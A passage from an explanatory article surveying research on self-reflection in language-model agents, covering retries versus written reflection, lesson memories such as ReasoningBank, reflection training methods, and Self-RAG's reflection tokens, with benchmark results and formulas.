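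Luck doesn't explain these gains. The models weren't told whether their first attempts had succeeded, so simply replacing those with second attempts would on average have left scores unchanged. Results were more mixed where checking is harder. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports gains with and without outside help, and finds that outside help makes the gains steadier.

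Many tasks for agents have no single right answer and are hard to check. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question had to invite an obvious but wrong answer, have one correct answer and not copy a published question. Other models judged the questions, and each model then tried to replace its failed ones, either using advice it had written for itself or simply retrying. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% on average, but this figure includes the plain retries, and the share could not fall because valid questions were kept. When a second attempt also failed, it had the same kind of fault in 88.8% of cases after a plain retry and in about 84% after written advice, even though the model had just described that fault in its advice.

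### Reflection against plain retries from the same first attempt

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives agents rich feedback and compares reflection with plain retries over many attempts, a combination none of these studies has. It tests 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models as coding agents that write programs for large planning problems, such as where to open warehouses or how to cut stock material with little waste.

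The task required one of two methods. In Benders decomposition, a master problem makes the main decisions, such as which warehouses to open, and smaller problems return constraints that rule out poor choices. Column generation starts with a few building blocks, such as ways of cutting one piece of stock, and keeps adding new ones while they could improve the solution. Both methods are easy to implement with subtle errors, and a faulty program can still return a plausible result.

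To succeed, a program had to pass three checks:

1. It ran without error within 60 seconds.
2. Its solution was valid, and a language model acting as judge agreed, after reading the code, that the program really used the prescribed method.
3. The value of its solution was within 1% of the best possible value, which the agent never saw.

The 12 models and 81 problems made 972 model-problem pairs. Each pair had a single first attempt, and both kinds of retry started from it. For a plain retry, the agent began a new session with the original task. For a reflective retry, the same model, in a separate call, read the failed program, its output and the judge's explanation, and wrote advice. The agent received this advice and the old program for its next attempt. Each series ended at the first success or after ten attempts.

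The shared first attempt removes one source of luck, because neither method can start with an easier set of failures. The agents succeeded on 853 first attempts and failed on 119. About two thirds of the failures came from three models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna.

| Attempts allowed | Solved with plain retries | Solved with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853 | 853 |
| 2 | 920 | 947 |
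| 3 | 936 | 963 |
| 10 | 963 | 970 |

A single retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119 failures, compared with 67 for a plain retry. Reflection solved 963 pairs within three attempts, while plain retries took ten to reach the same total. After ten attempts, reflection was ahead by only seven pairs.

Plain retries again did worse than the simple formula predicts. If each had succeeded 56% of the time, as the first one did, nine retries would have solved practically all 119 failures, but they solved 110. They fell short because a model can repeat the same mistake across attempts. On one cutting problem, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in all ten independent attempts.

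### Why it helps to name the defect

That mistake was in how the program labeled its solution. Each program had to report its solution as "optimal" or only "feasible", and the instructions allowed "optimal" only if the program had proved that no better solution exists. Claude Sonnet 5's program met the orders with 87 pieces of stock, which was the best possible result. But it had only shown that 87 was the best result using the cutting patterns it had generated, and a pattern outside that set might have allowed 86.

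The missing proof is short. Let $z^*$ be the true minimum number of pieces. Let $z_{\mathrm{LP}}$ be the minimum if the program may use fractions of a pattern, and $z_{\mathrm{IP}}(K)$ the best whole-number result from the generated patterns $K$. Once no new pattern can improve the fractional result,

$$z_{\mathrm{LP}} \le z^* \le z_{\mathrm{IP}}(K).$$

The true minimum is a whole number, so the program's result is provably optimal if $z_{\mathrm{IP}}(K)$ equals $z_{\mathrm{LP}}$ rounded up. For example, a result of 87 pieces would be optimal if the fractional minimum were 86.3, but if it were 85.8, 86 pieces might still be enough.

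The judge's explanation pointed out the unproved claim, and the reflection turned this into advice to compare the two bounds. The next program returned the same 87 pieces but called them optimal only if the bounds matched, and the judge accepted it. A plain retry had the same rule in its instructions but no information that the previous program had broken it.

After the judge rejected a program's method, the next reflective attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. After a program missed the 1% target, the next attempt succeeded in only 25 of 64. In those 64 cases, the agent was told only that the value had to improve, not how far off it was. The fault could be in any part of the program, and the agent had to solve the credit assignment problem of finding it alone, whereas the judge's explanation identified the fault in the programs it rejected. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving the agent the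 program's own upper and lower bounds, which could help it locate the fault.

The gap between 41 of 44 and 25 of 64 probably overstates the value of better feedback, because the defects also differed in difficulty. A program can comply with the labelling rule just by reporting "feasible", which carries no penalty. Fixing a solution whose objective value is several per cent too high may require a different algorithm.

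The labelling rule also accounts for much of reflection's overall lead. Judges rejected 96 programs for unproved claims of optimality, and 92 of them came from Claude Sonnet 5. Cheng and colleagues recalculated the results, accepting these claims wherever the solution was otherwise good enough. The lead after one retry fell from 27 pairs to 8, with 951 solved against 943. It fell from 27 to 10 after three attempts, and from 7 to 5 after ten. The rule is reasonable, since a user may stop searching once a solution is labelled "optimal". But reflection made a much smaller difference for the other 11 models than in the overall results, and GPT-6 Luna solved one problem fewer with it after three attempts.

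The remaining lead can't be credited to the written reflection alone, because the reflective agent also received its old program and, indirectly, the judge's explanation, while the plain retry received neither. Separating these effects would take a third group of agents that got the old program and the raw feedback but no advice. The number of attempts is also an incomplete measure of the resources used. Nine of the eleven models with comparable records used more tokens with reflection, although Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna took less time overall because they needed fewer attempts.

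### Faster recovery and final reach

On DecompGym, specific feedback combined with reflection clearly led to faster recovery. Its effect on how many problems an agent can eventually solve is harder to judge, because plain retries left only nine pairs unsolved. The older experiment by Huang and colleagues had no plain retries, so it can't measure speed of recovery against them. It does show why final scores on multiple-choice tests can mislead, since a random guesser also gets everything right if it has enough attempts and each is checked against an answer key.

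Final success rates are easier to compare on tasks that agents still often fail. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models up to six attempts each at small web-page tasks from the MiniWoB collection and at purchases in WebShop. As in DecompGym, both methods shared the first attempt.

| Environment | Model | Plain retries | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
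| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Reflexion solved more tasks in four of the six settings and fewer in the two with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano is well outside the margin of error, and it means that Reflexion can work in WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues saw no improvement in 2023.

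A reflection can also keep an agent pursuing the wrong approach. In one WebShop run, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the agent without them looked at a different product and succeeded on its second. To study this effect, Bai and colleagues returned to HotPotQA and ALFWorld with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. On HotPotQA, the agent scored one or two points higher with reflections on attempts two to four, but after five attempts it had solved 49% of the questions with them and 50% without. Plain retries with an answer key had raised the score from 36% to 50%.

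On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections reached 76.1% on the third attempt and then stopped improving. The agent without reflections ended at 74.6%. When the harness randomly withheld the reflections before a quarter of the retries, the agent reached 81.3%. Bai and colleagues conclude that an agent has to balance using what it has learned against trying something else. They also point out that the agent solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only with plain retries. That is weaker evidence, because two series of plain retries would also succeed on somewhat different tasks by chance.

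Their own method, VEX², has a language model list several possible plans after a failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. In one case, the model failed to buy a foundation in a particular shade and had five attempts left. It assigned three to trying a different product, two to rechecking the current product's options and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² solved more tasks than plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 percentage points, although the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX were within the margin of error.

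## ReasoningBank and trained reflection: carrying lessons to new tasks

In most of the experiments so far, agents retried the task they had just failed. Outside a benchmark, the next task is usually different. In BenchTrace, where the lesson and the next attempt mostly came from different recordings, Reflexion made little difference. Researchers have tried two ways to get more lasting value from failures. One is to store lessons as text and look up suitable ones for each new task. The other is to train the model, either to write better reflections or to act as it would after reading one.

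### A memory of strategies

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave an agent a long series of different tasks and never told it whether it had succeeded. Its memory is empty at first. Each task then goes through the same cycle:

1. The harness compares the description of the new task with those of earlier tasks, finds the most similar one and adds the lessons from it to the prompt.
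2. The agent works on the task in a ReAct loop. The prompt asks it to discuss at each step whether it wants to use each lesson.
3. The same language model, now acting as judge, reads the request, the trajectory and the final state of the page, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
4. After a success, a prompt asks the model why the attempt worked. After a failure, a different prompt asks for the cause and a way to prevent it. Either prompt allows at most three lessons.
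5. The harness adds the new lessons to the memory. It never merges or deletes old ones.

Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. The prompts instruct the model to write lessons that would apply beyond one website or request. In one example, the agent has to find the date of a customer's first purchase in an online shop. Without memory, it looks at the "Recent Orders" table and gives the date of the latest purchase. With memory, a stored hint leads it to the full order history, where it finds the right date. This hint gives the agent a better way to search without containing the answer, unlike the lamp's location in the mug run.

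Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank mainly on 684 tasks from WebArena, which consists of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. WebArena's own checks determined the scores, and the agent never saw the results. They compared ReasoningBank with two older kinds of memory. Synapse stores whole successful trajectories, and AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) stores routines extracted from them.

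| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

The agent had only one attempt at each task, so these gains can't come from retrying. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the memory raised total token use by only about 4%, including the judge and the extraction of lessons, because the agent needed fewer steps. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the share of bugs fixed rose from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro. On Mind2Web, which scores individual choices on recorded web pages, the share of correct steps rose by 1.2 to 4.7 points.

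Most WebArena tasks stay within one site, and the agent keeps returning to the same few sites, so a lesson about finding old orders has many chances to be useful. The evidence is much thinner for the 29 tasks that span several sites. ReasoningBank raised the number solved from three to four with Flash, from two to four with Pro and from zero to one with Claude.

### What failures add, and what a wrong verdict costs

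Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much lessons from failures contribute. Of the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 73 (39.0%) without memory, 87 (46.5%) with lessons only from attempts that the judge considered successful, and 93 (49.7%) when lessons from failures were included. Lessons from successes therefore added 14 tasks, and lessons from failures added six more. Each score has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so those six could be chance.

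This suggests that agents with no failures to study can still benefit a good deal from writing down why something worked. The form of the lesson also appears to matter. Adding failed attempts raised Synapse's score only from 40.6% to 41.7% and lowered AWM's from 44.4% to 42.2%. A plausible reason is that a stored trajectory or routine serves as an example to follow, and agents should not follow a failed attempt.

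The labels "success" and "failure" come from a model, so they can be wrong. On the shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time, so roughly one attempt in four went to the wrong prompt. To measure the effect of such errors, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with simulated judges whose accuracy they set between 50% and 100%. The agent's success rate was highest with perfect verdicts, but it varied little between 70% and 90% accuracy.

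This tolerance makes sense because in ReasoningBank the attempt is already over, and the verdict only determines how the model looks back on it. Advice to check the full order history, for example, is sound whichever prompt produced it. In Reflexion's programming experiments, by contrast, a false report of failure could lead the agent to damage a correct program.

However, the simulated judges made mistakes at random, and a real judge may not. If a model mistakes the latest purchase for the first one while acting, it may well accept the same answer while judging. Mistakes the agent doesn't notice, which are the ones it most needs to learn from, would then enter the memory as successful strategies.

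With more attempts per task, the comparison can depend less on a single verdict. In an extension called MaTTS, the agent makes five attempts at each task, and the model extracts lessons by comparing them. This raised Flash's success rate on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%, measured on one randomly chosen attempt per task.

### Rewarding only the reflection

The memory can't help much if the model writes poor lessons, and Reflexion's results with small models suggest that some models do. Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, therefore trained models to reflect. If a model fails a task, it writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again with the explanation in its context. If the retry succeeds, the model is rewarded for the explanation.

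The training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes a group of reflections on one failure. Reflection $i$ gets the reward $R_i = 1$ if its retry succeeds and $R_i = 0$ if not. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation. If two of eight retries succeed, their reflections get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group teaches the model nothing.

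Bensal and colleagues set the advantage to zero for every token outside the reflection, so the tokens in the correct answer get no reward. They wanted the model to learn to reflect in general instead of specialising in one task.

The experiments used two tasks. In function calling, the model has to choose the right software tool and fill in its parameters, and the evaluator compares the result with an answer key. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For example, it can make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23 as $(4 \times 23 - 73) \times 4$. The evaluator can check the equation with simple arithmetic, so it needs no answer key. The table gives the accuracy on the first attempt and after the model reflects on and retries the questions it got wrong.

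| Task | Model | Untrained, first attempt | Untrained, with retry | Trained, first attempt | Trained, with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Function calling | Qwen2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Function calling | Qwen2-72B | 73.7% | 76.6% | not trained | not trained |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
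| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-72B | 45.2% | 49.9% | not trained | not trained |

With a retry, both trained 7-billion-parameter models slightly outperformed untrained models ten times their size. Training also improved recovery from failure. On Countdown, the smallest model repaired 4% of its failures before training and 16% afterwards. A plain retry would have repaired some of these too, but Bensal and colleagues did not test one.

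The larger gain came on the first attempt, before the model had written any reflection. For the smallest model on Countdown, first-attempt accuracy rose by 29 points. Bensal and colleagues suspect that the training improved reasoning in general, but their own tests provide little evidence of this. On four standard benchmarks, including two maths tests, the trained models mostly scored within a point of their results before training, and all the larger changes were drops.

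A simpler explanation is that a reflection on a failed Countdown problem is full of advice about Countdown, so rewarding the reflection also teaches the model the task, even if the answer gets no reward. The models improved on new problems of the kind they had trained on. Bensal and colleagues left transfer to other kinds of task for future work.

### Learning to act as if the advice were there

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, train the model on its corrected attempts too. After an attempt, the model names the turn $k$ at which it went wrong and writes guidance. The harness returns to that turn, and the model continues from there with the guidance in its prompt. If $\tau_{<k}$ is the original attempt up to that turn and $\tau'_{\geq k}$ is the new continuation, the corrected attempt used for training is

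$$(\tau_{<k},\ \tau'_{\geq k}).$$

This example leaves out the guidance, so the model learns to make the better choice without it. R3L also ignores the steps before turn $k$ during training, because they are the same in both attempts and can't explain the difference between them. It gives successful attempts extra weight, because the many failures on hard tasks would otherwise dominate.

The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B earned an average reward of 0.720 in the ALFWorld household game after ordinary GRPO training, 0.878 after Shi and colleagues' version of Reflect, Retry, Reward, and 0.928 after R3L. In WebShop, its average rewards were 0.614, 0.559 and 0.663, in the same order. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less, especially in ALFWorld, where it already reached 0.933 with ordinary GRPO and got 0.948 with R3L.

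An ablation with the small model suggests that reflection matters more in WebShop than in ALFWorld. Without the reflect-and-retry step, R3L still reached 0.894 in ALFWorld, so most of its lead over GRPO there came from the other changes to training. In WebShop, its score fell to 0.628, erasing about 70% of its lead. There is also some evidence of transfer within mathematics. After training on one collection of problems, the larger model scored 0.658 with R3L on a separate test, Math500, compared with 0.572 with GRPO.

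Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, gathered lessons from a much wider range of settings. They built 557 simulated online services, each with its own database and tools, and had the tools sometimes return errors from a collection of 24,510 real ones. Nine language models attempted the same tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at each task and extracted 1,170 recovery rules.

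The first training stage resembles R3L. With a matching rule in its prompt, Qwen3-8B either continued from the first wrong turn of a failed attempt or restarted the task. If an automatic check confirmed that the task was complete, the attempt became a training example, with the rule removed. Other examples trained the model to respond to corrections from a simulated user.

In the second stage, the model acted without any rules, and training then compared two probabilities for each token it had written. For a token $a$, the preceding text $h$ and a rule $\kappa$, the difference is

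$$\Delta = \log \pi(a \mid h, \kappa) - \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

A positive value means the model would have been more likely to write the token if it had seen the rule. Training reinforces such tokens. This gives feedback on individual decisions, which eases the credit assignment problem.

Agent-Reflex scored an average of 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the untrained model and 44.7 for the same model with Reflexion. On tasks with unreliable tools and users, it scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 and 13.7. These benchmarks are separate from the simulated services, so the training carried over to new settings.

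It is less clear how much of this came from reflection. Agent-World, which trains the same base model in similar simulated services without recovery rules, reached 53.6 on the five benchmarks, so everything Agent-Reflex adds would account for about five points. Similarly, in the ablation on customer-service tasks with noise, the full system scored 25.7 points more than the untrained model, but removing any one reflection component lowered its score by at most 4.6 points.

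### Materials discovery, where no attempt simply fails

Most of these methods rely on knowing whether an attempt succeeded or failed. Scientific research often lacks such a clear result, and *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that reflects this. An agent receives a set of chemical elements and proposes crystal structures made from them, one at a time. After each proposal, a program returns the structure's predicted energy. The agent has to find as many new stable materials as possible within a limited number of proposals, which was 50 in the original experiments.

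A material is stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other known materials. The lowest energies that known materials and their mixtures can reach form a boundary, the convex hull. Let $H_t$ be the set of materials known after $t$ proposals and $\Delta_{\mathrm{hull}}(s, H_t)$ the energy of material $s$ above the boundary. The benchmark counts $s$ as stable if

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{hull}}(s, H_t) \leq \epsilon,$$

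where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Every proposal joins the set of known materials and can lower the boundary, so a material that looked stable early in the search may no longer count at the end.

In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?* (ICML 2026), Tan, Tsang and Qian gave a ReAct agent a memory of reflections on its earlier searches. The agent ran eight searches in each of 30 chemical systems. With reflection, it found 4.6 more new stable materials per search using Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 6.5 more using Qwen3.5-122B. The number also tended to rise from one search to the next. Tan and colleagues attribute the gains to the memory because luck alone would not explain this trend.

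Reflection is harder here than in the household game. A search that succeeds in finding six materials may still have missed twenty others. The energy measures how close a candidate came to being stable but doesn't indicate how to change it. Each proposal can involve many reasoning steps, which makes credit assignment harder. The agent also has to divide its proposals between promising families of compounds and unexplored ones.

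With reflection, the agents concentrated on families near the boundary and covered fewer compositions. That worked well in the systems tested, but Tan and colleagues warn that it could make an agent settle too early where stable materials are rarer, a case they did not test. VRL-Bench showed a similar risk in WebShop, where an agent with reflections kept pursuing the wrong product. The materials agents also sometimes failed to follow their own reflections, as Li and colleagues had seen on small web pages.

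These gains appeared over repeated searches of the same chemical systems. A note that a certain family of compounds lies near the boundary helps in those systems but may not help with other elements.

### What makes a lesson transfer

Even a narrow fact can help with a new task. *Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents* (Azam, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2025) gives the example of a note that a recipe site has no filter for preparation time, which applies to every later search on that site. General procedures, such as checking a complete list before naming its first entry, apply most widely because they don't depend on a particular site.

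Azam and colleagues tested such notes on 70 WebArena tasks, all different from the tasks the notes were based on. The success rate rose by 11 points, both with reflections and with short summaries of earlier attempts. Including the complete earlier trajectories added only 6 points. On tasks that the agent had failed without memory, the gain was 28 points, but this figure probably overstates the benefit, because a plain retry would also have solved a few of them.

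Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. They store each lesson as a small set of additional weights, which the harness loads when the agent fails a similar task. They trained 28 lessons on failures at the easiest level of GAIA, a collection of research questions for AI assistants, and applied them to 86 harder questions. The agent answered 40.7% correctly at first and 51.2% after retrying with these lessons, compared with 43% after two attempts without lessons.

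The harness also has to select the right lesson, because even a sound one can distract the agent when it doesn't fit the task. Kansal and colleagues found that an agent did worse with a mismatched lesson than with none. In ReasoningBank, success on the shopping tasks was 49.7% with lessons from the most similar task, but fell to 46.0% with lessons from two tasks and 44.4% with four.

How reliably a system must judge failure depends on how it uses the judgement. In ReasoningBank, a wrong judgement can leave a misleading note in memory, but the agent may disregard the note, and people can read and delete it. In Reflect, Retry, Reward, the judgement is the only source of reward, so a judge that accepted plausible but wrong answers would train the model to write reflections that lead to them. Countdown avoids this problem because anyone can check the arithmetic, but few web tasks come with such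 a check.

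## Self-RAG: a model trained to grade its own text

Self-RAG has a model judge its sentences while it is still writing the answer, whereas in Reflexion and ReasoningBank a model reviews an attempt only after it ends. Self-RAG builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program called a retriever finds passages related to a request, for example in Wikipedia, and the harness adds them to the prompt. The language model can then draw on these passages as well as what it learned in training.

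Ordinary RAG retrieves a fixed number of passages for every request, even when none are needed, as for a poem about a sunset, and nothing ensures that the model's answer agrees with them. Asai and colleagues presented Self-RAG at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wanted a model that retrieves passages only when they help and checks its sentences against them.

### Four kinds of grade

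The model expresses its grades as reflection tokens, which are special items added to its vocabulary. A reflection token gives a verdict without an explanation, so it carries far less information than the paragraph about the mug and the lamp. Asai and colleagues defined four groups of these tokens.

| Group | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Would looking something up help at this point? | yes, no, keep using the current passage |
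| Relevance | Does this passage help with the request? | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Does the passage back up the statement? | fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Is the answer helpful and informative? | 1 to 5 |

By design, the usefulness score doesn't depend on factual accuracy, so a clear answer with the wrong date can still get a 5. Support measures only agreement with the passage, so if the model faithfully repeats an error from the passage, the statement counts as fully supported.

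### How the model learns to grade

People could have graded thousands of sentences by hand, but that would have been expensive. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 instead and passed its judgement on in stages:

1. GPT-4 graded between about 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each group of tokens.
2. A smaller model, the critic, learned to predict these grades. It was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.
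3. The critic went through about 150,000 existing pairs of requests and answers. Where it judged that a passage would help, the retriever supplied one, and the critic inserted its grades into the text.
4. A second model, the generator, learned to continue these annotated texts. Users interact only with the generator, which no longer needs the critic.

One of the requests in step 3 is for the release date of season 7 of *The Walking Dead*. The original answer is just "October 23, 2016". The annotated version starts with a token for "yes, retrieve", followed by a Wikipedia passage about the season and a token for "relevant". The date comes next, with tokens for "fully supported" and a usefulness of 5.

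The generator's training data also has to include bad grades, or the generator would learn to give only good ones. When the critic found no passage that supported a sentence, the procedure inserted one of the unsuitable passages, chosen at random, with its unfavourable grade.

Let $x$ be the request, $y$ the text of the answer and $r$ the inserted tokens. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

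$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y, r \mid x)\right].$$

This is the same objective as in imitation learning, except that the model imitates grades as well as text. The inserted passages don't count towards the objective, because the model should learn to use passages rather than write them. The method needs no reward and no second model running during training, so it takes much less compute than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

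Each stage can add errors. Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's grades per group and agreed with 95% of those for retrieval and relevance, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness. The critic matched GPT-4's grades 93.8% of the time for retrieval, 93.5% for support, 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness. Relevance has only two possible grades, so 80.2% is less impressive than it looks. For usefulness, many disagreements were between neighbouring scores such as 4 and 5.

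The model is trained only on grades for text that others have written. Experiments are needed to show whether it can judge its own sentences equally well.

### Choosing between continuations

The model writes its answer in segments, which in the experiments were single sentences. Before each segment, it assigns a probability to each retrieval token. The harness calls the retriever if

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta.$$

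The threshold $\delta$ was 0.2 in most experiments, so the harness could retrieve passages even when the model gave "no" the higher probability. It was 0 on tasks that required citations, so the harness always retrieved passages for them.

The model then writes a separate continuation for each passage, in parallel, and grades it. For a passage $d$ and a continuation $y_t$, the score is

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\,s_{\text{use}}.$$

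The first term is the probability that the model gives to the text itself. The others turn the grades into numbers, using the probability of every possible token instead of only the most likely one:

- $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant".
- $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported".
- $s_{\text{use}}$ is the average usefulness on a scale on which 1 counts as −1, 3 as 0 and 5 as +1.

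The default weights were 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The harness uses beam search, which keeps the two best partial answers after each segment, continues both, and returns the best complete answer.

Suppose a user asks in which year a person first walked on the Moon. The probabilities below are invented. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60, because it can probably answer without retrieval. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so the harness retrieves two passages. One is about Apollo 11, whose crew landed in 1969, and the other is about Apollo 8, whose crew orbited the Moon in 1968 without landing.

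| | Apollo 11 passage | Apollo 8 passage |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | "It was in 1969." | "It was in 1968." |
| Probability of the text | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Relevance: p(relevant) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Support: p(fully), p(partially) | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| Support score | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| Usefulness: p(5), p(4), p(3) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Usefulness score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.60 + 0.95 + 0.875 + 0.40 = 2.825 | 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.35 = 1.85 |

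The harness would have chosen 1968 based on the probability of the text alone. The grades reverse the order, and most of the difference comes from the support grade. The two sentences have nearly the same usefulness score because both answer the question directly.

Operators can change the weights without retraining the model. In tests by Asai and colleagues, giving support a higher weight made citations more accurate but the text less fluent. The harness can also discard any continuation whose passage gives it no support.

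This only helps if the grades are right. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model retrieved a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris. It named Harris as the author and graded the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported. Asai and colleagues had people check a sample of 50 outputs and found such errors to be fairly rare. The support grades matched human judgement 90% of the time for short factual questions and 85% for biographies.

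### What the tokens added in 2023

The most informative baseline in the original experiments is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same requests and answers, but without reflection tokens or passages. It received retrieved passages only when answering the test questions. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Test | Fine-tuned without tokens | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA: questions about obscure subjects | 48.7 | 54.9 |
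| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 57.3 | 66.4 |
| PubHealth: true or false health claims | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge: multiple-choice science | 65.8 | 67.3 |
| Biographies: factual accuracy | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| ASQA: expected answers included | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA: citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 |
| ASQA: citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 |

ASQA consists of ambiguous questions that call for a longer answer with sources. Citation precision measures whether the cited passages support the statements. Self-RAG leads by more than 60 points on both citation measures, far more than on any other measure in the table. However, its answers contained slightly fewer of the expected facts, with an exact-match score of 30.0 against 31.0.

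The way Self-RAG writes explains much of this. It produces each sentence from a single passage, so the harness can cite that passage, and the support score favours sentences that match their source. The baseline received several passages at once and was instructed to cite them with numbers in brackets. Its training examples contained no passages to cite, and it mostly failed to follow the instruction. ChatGPT with retrieved passages reached a precision of 65.1 and a recall of 76.6, so a more capable model could cite well without reflection tokens.

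Self-RAG's answers also matched its sources more closely. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models Asai and colleagues examined.

They also ran an ablation with a smaller training set of 50,000 examples.

| Variant | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA, expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
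| Training without passages or tokens | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Training with one passage per example, no tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| No retrieval when answering | 24.7 | 73.0 | not tested |
| Retrieval only if the model generates "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | not tested |
| Only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| No support score in the selection | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

On PubHealth, what the model does while answering hardly affects its score. It scores 73.0 even without retrieval, and a model trained with passages but without reflection tokens scores 72.0. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training with passages rather than from self-grading.

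PopQA depends much more on retrieval, but the model generated "yes" to retrieval too rarely. When the harness retrieved only after a "yes", the score fell to 28.3, close to the result without any retrieval. The low threshold of 0.2 compensated for this. Choosing among several passages added 3.7 points compared with using only the top one, and the support score accounted for 1.4 points.

Asai and colleagues blame the missing critic for the drop to 18.1 on ASQA. But a model trained with neither passages nor tokens scored 31.0, so the lack of tokens can't be the whole explanation. Training on the top passage regardless of its quality may have caused some of the drop. The ASQA ablation used only 150 questions, too few to interpret differences of one or two points, and it includes no results for citations, where the full system gained most.

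### Selection instead of a second attempt

Unlike Reflexion, Self-RAG needs no failed attempt, makes no retry and stores no lesson for later. When the model marks a sentence as unsupported, it doesn't explain the problem or rewrite the sentence. In one biography, it wrote that a banker had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010. It correctly graded this sentence as contradicting the passage, which said the banker left in 2015, but kept the sentence in the answer with that grade.

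Self-RAG benefits from choosing among several candidates, so it depends on its grades to choose well. A random choice would gain nothing, as with plain retries without an answer key. Even good grades can't produce a correct answer if every candidate is wrong.

This also helps explain why Self-RAG can gain from judging itself when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse after reviewing their answers unaided. The passages may add information the model lacked, and comparing a sentence with a passage is easier than deciding from memory whether it is true. Self-RAG was also trained on thousands of examples of this judgement, whereas the models in the self-correction experiments were only prompted.

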